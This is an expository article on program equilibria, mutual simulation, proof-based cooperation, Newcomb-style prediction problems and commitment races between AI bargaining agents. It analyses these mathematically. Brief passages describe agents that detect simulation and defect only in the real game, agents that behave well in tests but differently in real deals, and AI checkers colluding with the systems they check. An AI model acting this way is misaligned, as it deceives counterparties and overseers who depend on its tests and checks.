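To see when defecting does not pay, suppose Bob submits some other program, which cooperates with probability p against Alice's. Alice's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. Bob keeps $1 whenever his program defects and receives $3 whenever hers cooperates, so he earns:

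(1 − p) + 3[ε + (1 − ε)p] = 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p

If ε is below 2/3, Bob's expected payoff rises with p, so he does best with a program that always cooperates, which earns him $3. At ε = 0.1, for example, a program that always defects would earn him only $1.30 on average. If ε is exactly 2/3, his expected payoff is $3 whatever he does, and if ε is higher, he does better by defecting.

This assumes that Bob's program acts the same way in a nested run as in the real game. If it could recognise nested runs, it could cooperate in all of them, defect in the real game and earn $4.

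Against an opponent that defects regardless, Alice's program earns $(1 − ε) on average, compared with the $1 she would get by defecting. A smaller ε therefore protects her better, but it also makes the chain of simulations longer.

The program also cooperates with one that would have cooperated anyway, although Alice could earn $4 by defecting against it. Filan thinks this is a flaw. Oesterheld is less sure, because a program that seems naive may be bait. Bob could choose at random between a program that always cooperates and one that defects if Alice's program would take advantage of the first. Oesterheld also points out that it is hard to define what Bob's program would do if Alice's defected, since the code that Bob's program reads already determines what Alice's program does.

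### Splitting the bill between a small and a large model

The following calculation does not come from any of the papers. Suppose a small firm and a large company both submit Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.1. Each run costs 1 unit for the firm's model and 20 for the company's, whoever does the running. The firm pays 1 for its own live run. Nine times in ten it also runs the company's model for 20, and nine times in ten that run calls the firm's model again, which puts the firm back where it started. Its average bill F therefore satisfies F = 1 + 0.9 × (20 + 0.9F), which gives:

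F = (1 + 0.9 × 20)/0.19 = 100

For the company, the same reasoning gives (20 + 0.9 × 1)/0.19 = 110. The two totals are nearly equal because both chains alternate between the two models. However, the firm uses 100 times the compute needed to run its own agent once, while the company uses only 5.5 times.

The firm can reduce its bill by stopping more often. The table shows average bills for different values of ε, including each side's live run.

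| Firm's ε | Company's ε | Firm's bill | Company's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 | 38 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 35 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15 | 27 |

The firm cuts its bill by 80% if it raises its own ε to 0.5. The company still has no reason to defect, because defecting would earn it $2.50 instead of $3. But if the company defects anyway, the firm averages $0.50 instead of $0.90.

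The firm's chain at ε = 0.1 includes about five runs of Mistral Large 4, which would cost a few cents in total if each run writes 1,500 tokens. Time is a bigger problem. Each run has to wait for the one inside it, so extra processors don't help. At 15 tokens a second, the speed of the single Apple computer that ran Large 4, those runs would take about eight minutes on average.

Simulation takes much less compute if only one side does it. Oesterheld notes that the regress disappears when the players submit their programs in turn. Suppose the company publishes a program that runs the firm's agent once and copies its move. The firm's best response is an agent that always cooperates, so the firm uses 1 unit of compute and the company uses 21. If the firm publishes such a program instead, the firm uses 21. Simulation takes less compute when the party with the larger model does it, but the firm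 then has to trust that the company is really running the program it published.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives another example in which one side does all the simulating. Alice has $3 and can keep it or send it to Bob, which doubles it to $6. Bob can then keep everything or return $4. In the paper's equilibrium, Bob submits a program that always returns the $4, and Alice submits one that runs Bob's program twice and sends the money only if it returned the $4 both times. If she ran it only once, Bob would do better with a program that kept everything a quarter of the time. That program would pass her check 75% of the time, and Bob would then earn $3 on average. His expected earnings would be $2.25, compared with $2 if he always returned the $4. When Alice runs the program twice, no rate of cheating earns Bob more than $2 on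 average.

### Working out the result without the runs

Filan suggested that all this back and forth was wasteful, and Oesterheld largely agreed. He proposed that a program could analyse the other program before running it. If it recognised the other as Oesterheld's own program, it could draw the length of the chain at random and work out the result directly. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it wouldn't need the length, because the last program cooperates and every other program copies it.

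That would save the firm nearly all of its 100 units of compute, but it works only because the rule is a few lines of readable code. If the company's agent instead shows the result of its rehearsal to a language model and lets the model decide what to do, the firm can't work out the answer from the code and has to run the model.

### Three or more agents

Suppose Carol joins the game, and each program stops at once with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the others. At ε = 0.1, a program starts 1.8 runs on average, those runs start an average of 3.24 more, and by the tenth level the average is about 357. Cooper and colleagues show that such a process may never finish. If h is the chance that a run ends, then h = ε + (1 − ε)h², because a run ends either at once or when both of the runs it starts have ended. The solutions are h = 1 and h = ε/(1 − ε). They prove that when ε is below one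 half, the chance of ending is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is one in nine when ε is 0.1. With ε above one half, the runs would end, but most programs would act without looking at the others.

In some games, each program can run just one of the others, chosen at random. This works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player who cooperates gives everyone 1 and each player who defects keeps 2. Cooperation is an equilibrium there if ε is at most 1/3. It doesn't work when a program has to punish a particular player. If Alice's program runs Bob's and Bob's defects, it may have been punishing Carol, and Alice's program would then punish the wrong player.

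Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program's time step is how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. Two numbers come before 0.04, so the program is at step 2. It runs copies of every program, including itself, on the list starting from 0.04. These copies are at step 0, so they act immediately. It also runs copies on the list starting from 0.35, which are at step 1. Every copy is at an earlier step than the program that runs it, so the process must end.

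The number of runs still grows quickly if the programs repeat work. Three programs at step 9, the average when ε is 0.1, would make 262,143 nested runs, nearly all of them duplicates. Storing and reusing the results cuts this to 27.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs with a shared list can reach any average payoffs that the players could achieve together. These outcomes are equilibria as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them to by punishing them jointly. Results of this type are called folk theorems.

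The programs in this equilibrium punish any player who uses private random numbers, which is a problem for an agent that needs a secret password. Oesterheld explains that the other players could predict the password, and that the scheme would rely on punishment to stop them from using it.

Without a shared list, each program has to run the others on private random numbers, and some of these equilibria disappear. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate alone grabs the gold, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both of them hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

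Suppose the first pirate grabs the gold three-quarters of the time, depending on a private random number. The other two run their simulations with different random numbers, so each detects the theft independently, with a probability of at most three-quarters. Both hire a lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75, which is more than cooperating would yield. The others could punish the thief by grabbing the gold themselves, but the thief would still average about 10.66. With a shared list of random numbers, both would detect the theft at the same time. Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared random numbers, no program that relies only on simulation can make full cooperation an equilibrium here.

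Separate developers would have to agree on a source of shared numbers and on how to read it. Oesterheld concedes that this is a drawback of the newer design. His two-player program does not need such an agreement. The programs still finish if their values of ε differ slightly, but their behavior becomes harder to predict.

### One simulation that both sides watch

Two agents could also share a single simulation. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a hypothetical device that holds both agents' code, plays out their interaction and shows them the result before they act. One simulation is not enough to produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The real agents know they are real because they have just seen a simulation, and nothing they do then can affect the other's choice, so they defect.

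The device they study therefore gives the simulated agents a simulation to watch, and so on down. Each time the device would start another simulation, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that it doesn't, and the agents at that level have to act immediately. The agents at every other level see the results of all the simulations below them. No agent can tell whether someone above is watching, and all of them care only about what happens in the real game.

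Kovarik and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. Both agents can therefore use the grim trigger strategy, which cooperates until the other side defects and then always defects. With a refusal chance of 1%, an agent has a 1% chance of being in the real game, however many simulations it has watched. With the payoffs above, defecting earns it $4 if it is in the real game and otherwise leads to mutual defection, which pays $1. Defecting therefore earns $1.03 on average, compared with $3 for cooperating.

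The device doesn't reduce the total compute. With a refusal chance of 10%, there are ten interactions on average, including the real one. At 21 units each, they use 210 units, the same as the 100 and 110 that the firm and the company would use separately. But the device combines the computation, so the two sides could agree to split the 210 units according to their means, if they can find someone they both trust to run it.

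A known limit on compute can destroy this cooperation. Kovarik and colleagues show that joint simulation with a limited budget corresponds to a finitely repeated game. Suppose both agents know the device never runs more than 50 nested simulations. An agent that has seen 50 simulations must be real, so it defects. An agent that has seen 49 can't influence what happens at 50, so it defects too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first simulation. If neither agent knows of any limit, they can't identify a last simulation to reason back from.

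Joint simulation also supports unfair deals. Kovarik and colleagues describe an agent that demands to defect, while the other cooperates, whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by ten. With a 1% refusal chance and these payoffs, the agent making the demand averages about $3.10 and the victim about $2.70. The victim accepts because refusing would leave it with about $1.

The same problem affects program games. Oesterheld gives an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With these payoffs, the first earns $1.80 and the second $3.40. He has mixed feelings about folk theorems because they allow many bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual simulation makes agreements possible, but the parties still have to settle on one.

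### Proving what the other will do

A program can also avoid the regress by reasoning about the other program's code without running it. DupocBot(k) ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a mathematical proof, at most k characters long, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if k is large enough, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both searches would find it and both programs would cooperate, so P would be true. A proof system can establish this from the code. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, and both programs find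 it and cooperate. The search always ends because there are only finitely many strings of k characters to check.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014) studies programs of this kind with no limit on proof length. According to a note added to the paper in 2021, versions of its results for proofs of limited length had yet to be proved. For the basic case, Oesterheld cites a 2019 paper by Andrew Critch, which shows that two such programs can still cooperate if both limits are high enough.

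The two limits don't have to be equal. If both are long enough, the company gains nothing from being able to search for proofs a thousand times longer than the firm can. If the firm's limit is too short, its program defects. The company's program then finds no proof that the firm's program will cooperate, so it defects too, and both get $1. The firm's program cannot cooperate with a defector, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will too. Oesterheld's simulating program lacks this protection, since it sometimes cooperates without checking.

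More search power can lower a program's payoff. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes an opponent that cooperates unless it finds a proof that it is facing one particular program. Against DupocBot, its search fails and it cooperates. To predict this, DupocBot has to prove that the search will fail, and that proof may need to be longer than the search. Whether it fits within the same limit k is an open problem. If it doesn't, DupocBot defects against a cooperator and earns $4, whereas with a high enough limit it would find the proof, cooperate and earn $3.

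The default action also affects the outcome. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it proves that the other program will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other even though their default is to cooperate, because a proof of defection would make them defect, and Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues settled the open question of what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. They proved that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the two programs turns each into the other, so the programs must choose opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates.

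Proof-based and simulating programs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld considers a program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would lead the other program to cooperate. This is easy to prove about his simulating program, which either cooperates at once or runs the other program and copies its move. Both programs therefore cooperate, and at most one simulation is run, because the proof-based program never runs anything.

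All of this is far from practical for the models inside negotiating agents. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are more than 10^169 strings of 100 characters. Duclaux and colleagues call searching through them impractical and instead work out by proof what each program would do. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. Running the network in a repeatable mode shows what it does with one input, but a short proof would need a compact explanation of why billions of weights lead to "accept" and not "refuse", and nobody has one for a model of this size. Filan suggests reading the proofs as a stand-in for well-founded beliefs about the other side, but it is unclear whether something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

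### Seeing only part of the other program

Real negotiators usually know only part of what determines the other agent's behaviour. The seller in the four-price example might have the other agent's weights but not its briefing. Oesterheld mentions the reverse case, in which someone knows an agent's prompt but not its weights.

In a November 2026 paper, Duclaux and colleagues give each program a set of probabilities for which program it is facing. They measure transparency from 0, where the probabilities reveal nothing about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly. A program cooperates if the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with add up to at least a threshold, called its caution. They tested eight simple programs, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

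Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. Every population reached it in simulations where higher-earning programs became more common. Less cautious programs needed less transparency to cooperate. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 when the signal reflected how programs behaved and 0.07 when it reflected how similar their code was. At a caution of 1, only full transparency was enough.

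The sharp threshold depends partly on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proving that a search has failed. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The exact numbers come from eight toy programs and two ways of measuring similarity, so a firm can't use them to decide how much of its agent to reveal. Duclaux and colleagues expect a similar pattern in advanced language models but did not test any. They also worry that if one AI system is supposed to check another's work, cooperation between them may mean collusion against the people who rely on the check.

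Their mathematical results apply more widely than the experiments. Suppose a player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other side but acts differently. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium where each player submits one program, this player's action must be a best response to the other's. If both players can make such a switch, the possible outcomes are the same as if neither could see anything about the other's program. One example is switching to an agent that behaves well in tests but differently in real deals.

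The same result implies that one-way access leads to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose the company can read the firm's agent completely, while the firm learns nothing about the company's. The company can switch to defecting without the firm noticing, and defecting is always its best response, so it defects. The firm then does better by defecting too, even though the company can predict it perfectly. One-way reading was enough when Alice simulated the AI that the company Bobble offered to manage her savings, because only Bobble had a chance to cheat. In the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides can cheat, so the company has to let the firm read its agent too before either can do better than mutual defection.

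## A stronger predictor that gets the smaller share

When two sides divide a fixed sum, the one that can predict the other may end up with less. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a game in which two players each write down a whole number up to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise both get nothing.

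Suppose a person plays this game against an AI that predicts people perfectly, and the person knows it does. The person writes 9. The AI foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The person wins $9, knowing only that the AI predicts well and will take the best deal left. As in the commitment game with free simulation, the predicted player in effect moves first.

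Writing 9 is risky if the person isn't sure how the AI will respond. Let r be the probability that the AI predicts and responds in this way, and suppose that otherwise it writes 5. Writing 9 earns the person 9r on average, while writing 5 earns 5 for certain, so 9 is better when r is above about 56%. An AI with a reputation for predicting people well therefore faces larger demands than one that people think is guessing.

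### An agent built to refuse

A stronger predictor can also get the smaller share when it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose a company offers a small firm's agent a share of $100, and both get nothing if the agent refuses. The company has an exact copy of the agent and can test every offer on it first. If the firm never thought about simulation, its agent might accept anything from $20 up. The company finds this out, offers $20 and keeps $80. A firm that expects to be simulated could instead build an agent that refuses anything under $90. The copy then turns down every lower offer, so the company offers $90 and keeps $10.

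Rehearsing is still the company's best choice against that agent, since offering $50 without rehearsing would earn nothing. The company is worse off because firms expect it to rehearse. Suppose a company that couldn't rehearse would offer $50, and every firm's agent would accept. Once rehearsal is possible, a share s of firms switch to the stubborn agent, while the others still accept $20. The company now averages 80 − 70s dollars, which is less than $50 if more than about 43% of firms have switched.

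The stubborn agent needs the company to know its limit. If the limit appears only in a private briefing, a company that rehearsed with the wrong limit might offer $50, and both sides would get nothing. The firm therefore has a reason to publish its limit, contrary to the usual advice about reservation prices. It also has to prove that the published limit isn't a bluff.

Language models can lose by knowing more, as in the grocery negotiations, even when nobody has set such a trap. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), an agent that knew more about its partner than its partner knew about it tended to get less in return for its concessions. Sellers were especially accommodating. Knowing more about the buyer gave them a clearer idea of what to concede, whereas buyers tended to use that knowledge to hold back what the seller wanted.

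### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, has a similar structure, and decision theorists have long argued about it. A clear box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A very reliable predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to one-box.

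If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxing averages more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. But by the time the player chooses, the money is either in the box or not. A friend who could see inside would recommend taking both boxes in either case, because that adds $1,000.

Two standard theories of choice disagree here. Evidential decision theory recommends one-boxing because it judges an action by how well things tend to go for someone who takes it. Causal decision theory recommends two-boxing because it counts only what the action causes.

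Causal reasoning can also favour one-boxing if the predictor works by running a copy of the player. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that a good enough predictor must simulate the player in such detail that the player can't know whether they are the real person or the copy. In *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a simulated player's choice determines whether the predictor puts the million in the real box.

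Suppose a player thinks there is an even chance of being the copy and wants the real player to get as much as possible. The expected gain is then $500,000 from one-boxing and $500 from two-boxing. The paper adds that players who care only about their own fate should assume they are real, because a copy's choice can't affect its own fate. An agent working for a buyer would normally care about the buyer's real deal even while running as a copy.

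### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Gary Drescher, who writes on decision theory, thought of a version in which the player has more computing power than the predictor. Vladimir Slepnev posted it on the forum LessWrong in 2011 under the name "agent simulates predictor". The player is a program that can run the predictor, and does so before choosing. The predictor has the program's code but not enough computing power to run it.

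The agent now knows what is in the opaque box. If the predictor forecast one-boxing, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1 million. If it forecast two-boxing, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent therefore takes both either way. The predictor can work this out from the agent's code without running it, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets $1,000.

An agent too weak to simulate the predictor might one-box and get the million, $999,000 more than the stronger agent gets. The stronger agent loses this money because it treats the prediction as fixed once it has computed it, not because it has more compute. An equally strong agent that ran the predictor and then one-boxed regardless would also get the million. The AI wrote 1 in the demand game because it followed the same rule.

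One of the eight posts listed on LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page is about whether the problem is fair. The predictor gives the million to any agent that one-boxes, so it doesn't penalise agents for how they think. The problem would be unfair if it did, for example by leaving the box empty for any program above a certain size.

A more serious complaint is that the assumptions may contradict each other. An agent that can run the predictor could always do the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts, so no predictor can be reliable about every such agent. But an agent that only wants money has no reason to do this, so a predictor could still be reliable about it.

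### Whether the agent trusts the prediction

A formal version of the problem replaces the simulations with searches for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000, then to $1 million, $1,000 and finally $0, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. Each uses the axioms of either Peano arithmetic or ZFC, the usual foundation of mathematics. ZFC is stronger and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves about whole numbers is true.

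Suppose the agent uses ZFC with a limit on the length of proofs, and the predictor uses Peano arithmetic with no limit. The agent can prove that the predictor will foresee its choice, and therefore that one-boxing leads to $1 million. It finds no proof of a better result, so it one-boxes and gets the million.

With the two systems swapped, the agent has unlimited time and can check everything the predictor does, but its axioms are weaker, so it can't prove that the predictor's proofs are trustworthy. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent would find a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000 and would take both. The predictor therefore proves that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the box empty.

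The agent with more computing power does worse, but it also has less reason to believe the predictor. Some would say the agent should take both boxes if it can't tell whether the prediction is sound.

In another version, the predictor does try to run the agent. It predicts correctly if the agent's computation is small enough for it to run. Otherwise it may predict wrongly, for instance by assuming that the agent will two-box. An agent that plays many rounds can learn that one-boxing pays as long as it keeps its thinking short. To get the million, the stronger agent has to leave much of its computing power unused.

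### Choosing a policy before looking

An agent could also decide how to use a prediction before computing it. This is the idea behind updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a card game. In this version, Alice is equally likely to get a high or a low card, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

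If Alice has a low card, showing it brings p down to zero and costs her nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she has a high card, which averages 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she loses only 25 cents. So the best policy for the whole game is to hide a low card, even though showing it would be better at that moment. The drawback of choosing a policy in advance is that the earlier self has to foresee the situation, and an agent often thinks of new possibilities later.

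Abram Demski turns this into a procedure in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent uses a logical inductor, a method that assigns probabilities to claims it hasn't finished checking, such as what a long program will output, and improves them as it runs. The agent first runs the inductor briefly and uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy for acting on better ones. It then runs the inductor for longer and follows the policy.

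In the agent-simulates-predictor problem, the agent chooses its policy before it knows what the predictor did. The predictor is too weak to follow all of the agent's thinking, but it can follow the short early stage in which the agent chooses its policy, and respond to that policy, so the agent does best to choose one-boxing. If the predictor filled the box whenever the chance of one-boxing was at least 95%, the agent could one-box just over 95% of the time and earn about $50 more on average than by always one-boxing. If the amount in the box was proportional to that chance, the agent would always one-box, because each percentage point of two-boxing would gain $10 and lose $10,000.

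Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" because nothing in it determines how long the early stage should last. If the stage is too short, the agent chooses its policy using poor beliefs, and if it is too long, the agent already knows the prediction. He also expects results to change a great deal when two such agents stop at different points, but he doesn't work out what happens.

In the demand game, the AI could adopt a policy of writing 5 whatever it predicts. That kind of policy works in Newcomb's problem because the predictor can follow the computation that chose it, but a person playing against the AI can't follow any of its computation. If the person writes 9 anyway, the AI loses the $1 it could have had by writing 1.

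### Refusing to look

The AI could also choose not to predict the person at all. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed this for artificial superintelligence (ASI), arguing that an agent can resist the other side's influence by not simulating it until after committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The author still thought the proposal might help in a narrower case, where both sides rush to commit and their demands overlap a little, by preventing that overlap from leading to disaster.

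In the demand game, the AI has good reason to break a promise not to look, because once the person has written a number, looking can only help. If the number is 9, the AI can get $1 instead of nothing, and if it is 3, the AI can get $7 instead of $5. As in the commitment game, the other side can't check whether the promise was kept. A company that never downloaded a firm's weights could make the promise more convincingly, but if the weights are public, it could download them at any time. Refusing to look also gives up the benefits of simulation in other situations. Without simulation, Alice would turn down Bobble's offer to manage her savings.

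### Refusing unfair splits

The AI could also look and refuse a bad deal anyway. This can work well when the other side can read the AI's policy, as in the threat game. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the code of an AI that trades shares and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will crash the market, costing both of them at least $150 million, unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because $100 million is the smaller loss. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. Being readable protects an AI that would refuse to pay, because the researcher would foresee the refusal and never release the virus.

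If the AI in the demand game refused everything except an even split, it would get nothing from a person who wrote 9 regardless. If $5 is the fair share, it could instead accept a larger demand of d dollars with a probability slightly below 5/d, so that the person would expect to get slightly less than $5 by making it.

| Person writes | AI accepts | Person's average | AI's average |
|---|---|---|---|
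| 5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| 7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| 8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| 9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The rule also copes with honest disagreement. A person who sincerely believes that $6 is fair still gets a deal 83% of the time.

But the rule deters only a person who expects it. Let v be the person's probability that the AI follows the gentle rule, and suppose that otherwise the AI takes whatever is left. Writing 9 then earns the person 9(1 − v) + 4.95v on average, which is more than 5 unless v is above about 99%. If the AI's rule is instead to refuse every unfair demand, writing 9 earns 9(1 − v), which falls below 5 once v is above about 44%. The harsher rule is much better at deterring a doubtful opponent, but it leaves the AI with less when it fails to deter.

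This puts a large party with a closed model at a disadvantage. If the firm's agent refuses anything under $90, the company can see that in its rehearsals. The company may have an equally firm rule against offering more than $50, but the firm can't run the company's model or read its instructions, so it can't tell the rule from a bluff. The company could also drop the rule without anyone noticing, which makes its threats less credible and gives the firm little reason to lower its demand. If both sides keep to their rules, there is no deal, and the company's rule hasn't helped it.

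Even a visible rule might not settle what is fair. The firm could commit to punishing any company that insists on an even split, hoping the company will accept a different standard. The company could make a similar commitment in return.

### Racing to commit first

If commitments help, each side wants to commit before it has to respond to the other's commitment. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes this as a danger for consequentialists, by which he means agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how the situation came about. Such an agent threatens anyone likely to give in, and gives in to credible threats itself.

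The order of commitments depends on whether an agent commits before it learns what the other side has committed to, not on clock time. An agent can therefore go first by thinking less about its opponent, and so may commit before it has considered the consequences.

The demand game shows how much money players can lose this way. Suppose each player can either commit to demanding $9 without looking or wait and respond. If both wait, they get $5 each. If only one commits, that player gets $9 and the other gets $1. If both commit, they get nothing. When the other player commits with probability q, committing earns an average of 9(1 − q) dollars and waiting earns q + 5(1 − q). These are equal when q is 80%. In the equilibrium where both players commit 80% of the time, they get nothing in 64% of games and average only $1.80 each. There are also equilibria in which one player always commits and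 the other always waits, but the players may not agree on who should wait.

Agents that only want to protect themselves can also end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing bullies but define bullying slightly differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain.

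Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing $100, and Bob has no use for more than $50. The Nash solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of their maximum, which is $66.67 for Alice and $33.33 for Bob. If Alice insists on $66.67 and Bob on $50, their demands add up to $116.67, and each thinks the other is demanding an unfair share.

An obvious objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may lead them to commit before they are wise enough. He also thinks AIs could make more dangerous commitments than people, because they can change their own code and may find it easier to prove that they have done so. He offers an argument rather than an experiment, calls his claims "weakly held", and isn't certain that the problem is big.

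### Commitments with conditions

In DiGiovanni's 2026 model of AI bargaining, agents can make commitments more flexibly. Each agent eventually settles on a program that determines what it demands and what it does if talks fail. Before then, it can commit to part of a program, take more time to think, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other side's commitments.

In one of his examples, Alice's program demands everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree. It would take the whole sum from an agent that always accepts what is left, but it would not give in to an opponent who had committed to 90%. Alice can therefore avoid both a rigid demand and surrender, although the talks can still end in a fight.

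Closing a channel is a temporary way of refusing to look. Alice might close one until she can prove her own commitments, to show Bob that a high demand made in the meantime can't influence her. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob might do the same. His model doesn't assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, so they can lock in incompatible demands. The model sets out the available moves but doesn't calculate which gives the best outcome. It also has only two agents, so it leaves out reputation, which might help a large company whose many customers could see that it keeps its word.

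In this model, bargaining starts when both agents know which program the other has chosen. A company can't meet that condition just by announcing a rule if outsiders can't inspect its agent. DiGiovanni mentions tools for examining a model's internals, which could make its commitments verifiable, and written rules of conduct that outsiders could audit. It might be simpler for the large model to negotiate while a few lines of published code make the final decision. The other firm wouldn't need much computing power to read the code, but the company would have to prove that the code was really in charge, for example with a trusted execution environment.

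## Repeated games between a large machine and a small one

The bargainers discussed so far have had something to agree on, so a party could gain by being predictable. In a guessing contest there is nothing to agree on, because one side wins if it predicts the other's move and loses if it doesn't. Such contests are the simplest setting for studying whether the larger party can predict the smaller one.

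### Defying a prediction

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagines a person who cares more about surprising a predictor than about which option they take. He thinks this is common in card games, business, love and war. With two options, tossing a coin surprises the predictor half the time. A person who knows everything the predictor knows can surprise it every time by repeating its calculation and then doing the opposite. Scriven concludes that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, however much the predictor knows.

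*Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (Lewis and Richardson, 1966) points out that Scriven's argument works only if both sides finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the chooser will do, including the chooser's attempt to copy the prediction, and the chooser has to copy all of the predictor's work. The more compute one side has, the more the other needs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side has to run every step the other takes and then one more, so they can't both finish, whatever their budgets. If the chooser has time for 1,000 steps, a predictor with 2,000 predicts correctly, because the chooser runs out of time before it learns the prediction. A chooser with 3,000 steps could learn that predictor's prediction and do something else.

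Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be a chooser who defies it, and that for every chooser there could be a predictor who succeeds, but they see no reason to believe that a single chooser could defy every predictor. Giving the chooser unlimited time doesn't repair Scriven's argument, because an equally unlimited predictor would keep calculating, and neither would ever stop.

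Prediction becomes a contest of compute only between parties with equal access, because Scriven's chooser needs the predictor's data and method as well as enough compute. A firm that can't reproduce a prediction can't defy it, whatever its budget, unless it randomises.

### Programs that predict programs

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg proves a similar result for computer programs. His predictors read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

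For any predictor, there is a program that runs it on the sequence so far and outputs the opposite of its guess, which makes the predictor wrong every time. This program is only a few lines longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence produced by programs of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long. Randomizing its guesses doesn't get the predictor above 50%, since the program can estimate the odds of each guess and output the less likely digit.

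Legg's theorem holds even for predictors with unlimited time and data, but it is about the hardest sequence for each predictor. A simple predictor can still learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by zeros forever.

Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies a repeated game between a predictor and an evader, which sees the predictor's past guesses and tries to make the next one wrong. Hibbard proves that, for any limit on the evaders' running time, there is a predictor that eventually predicts every evader within that limit. In round n, it runs every possible evader program up to n bits long, keeps those that match the evader's moves so far, and uses the first of these in a fixed order to guess the next move. Swapping 0 and 1 turns this predictor into an evader that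 eventually escapes every predictor within the limit. The side that has enough compute to simulate all its possible opponents therefore eventually wins.

Nobody could run this predictor in practice. An evader program of 100 bytes is 800 bits long, so the predictor may not try it until round 800, when the predictor has to run about 10^241 programs. Hibbard cites an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations.

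He also tested programs that predict each other from lookup tables of past moves. Each side's table grew after a winning round and shrank after a losing one. Across a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the memory and kept it. Rewarding each win with more memory makes that outcome more likely, and he gives no figures for how much a larger table helped. When both sides made random moves more often, neither could keep all the memory.

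### Matching pennies against a small machine

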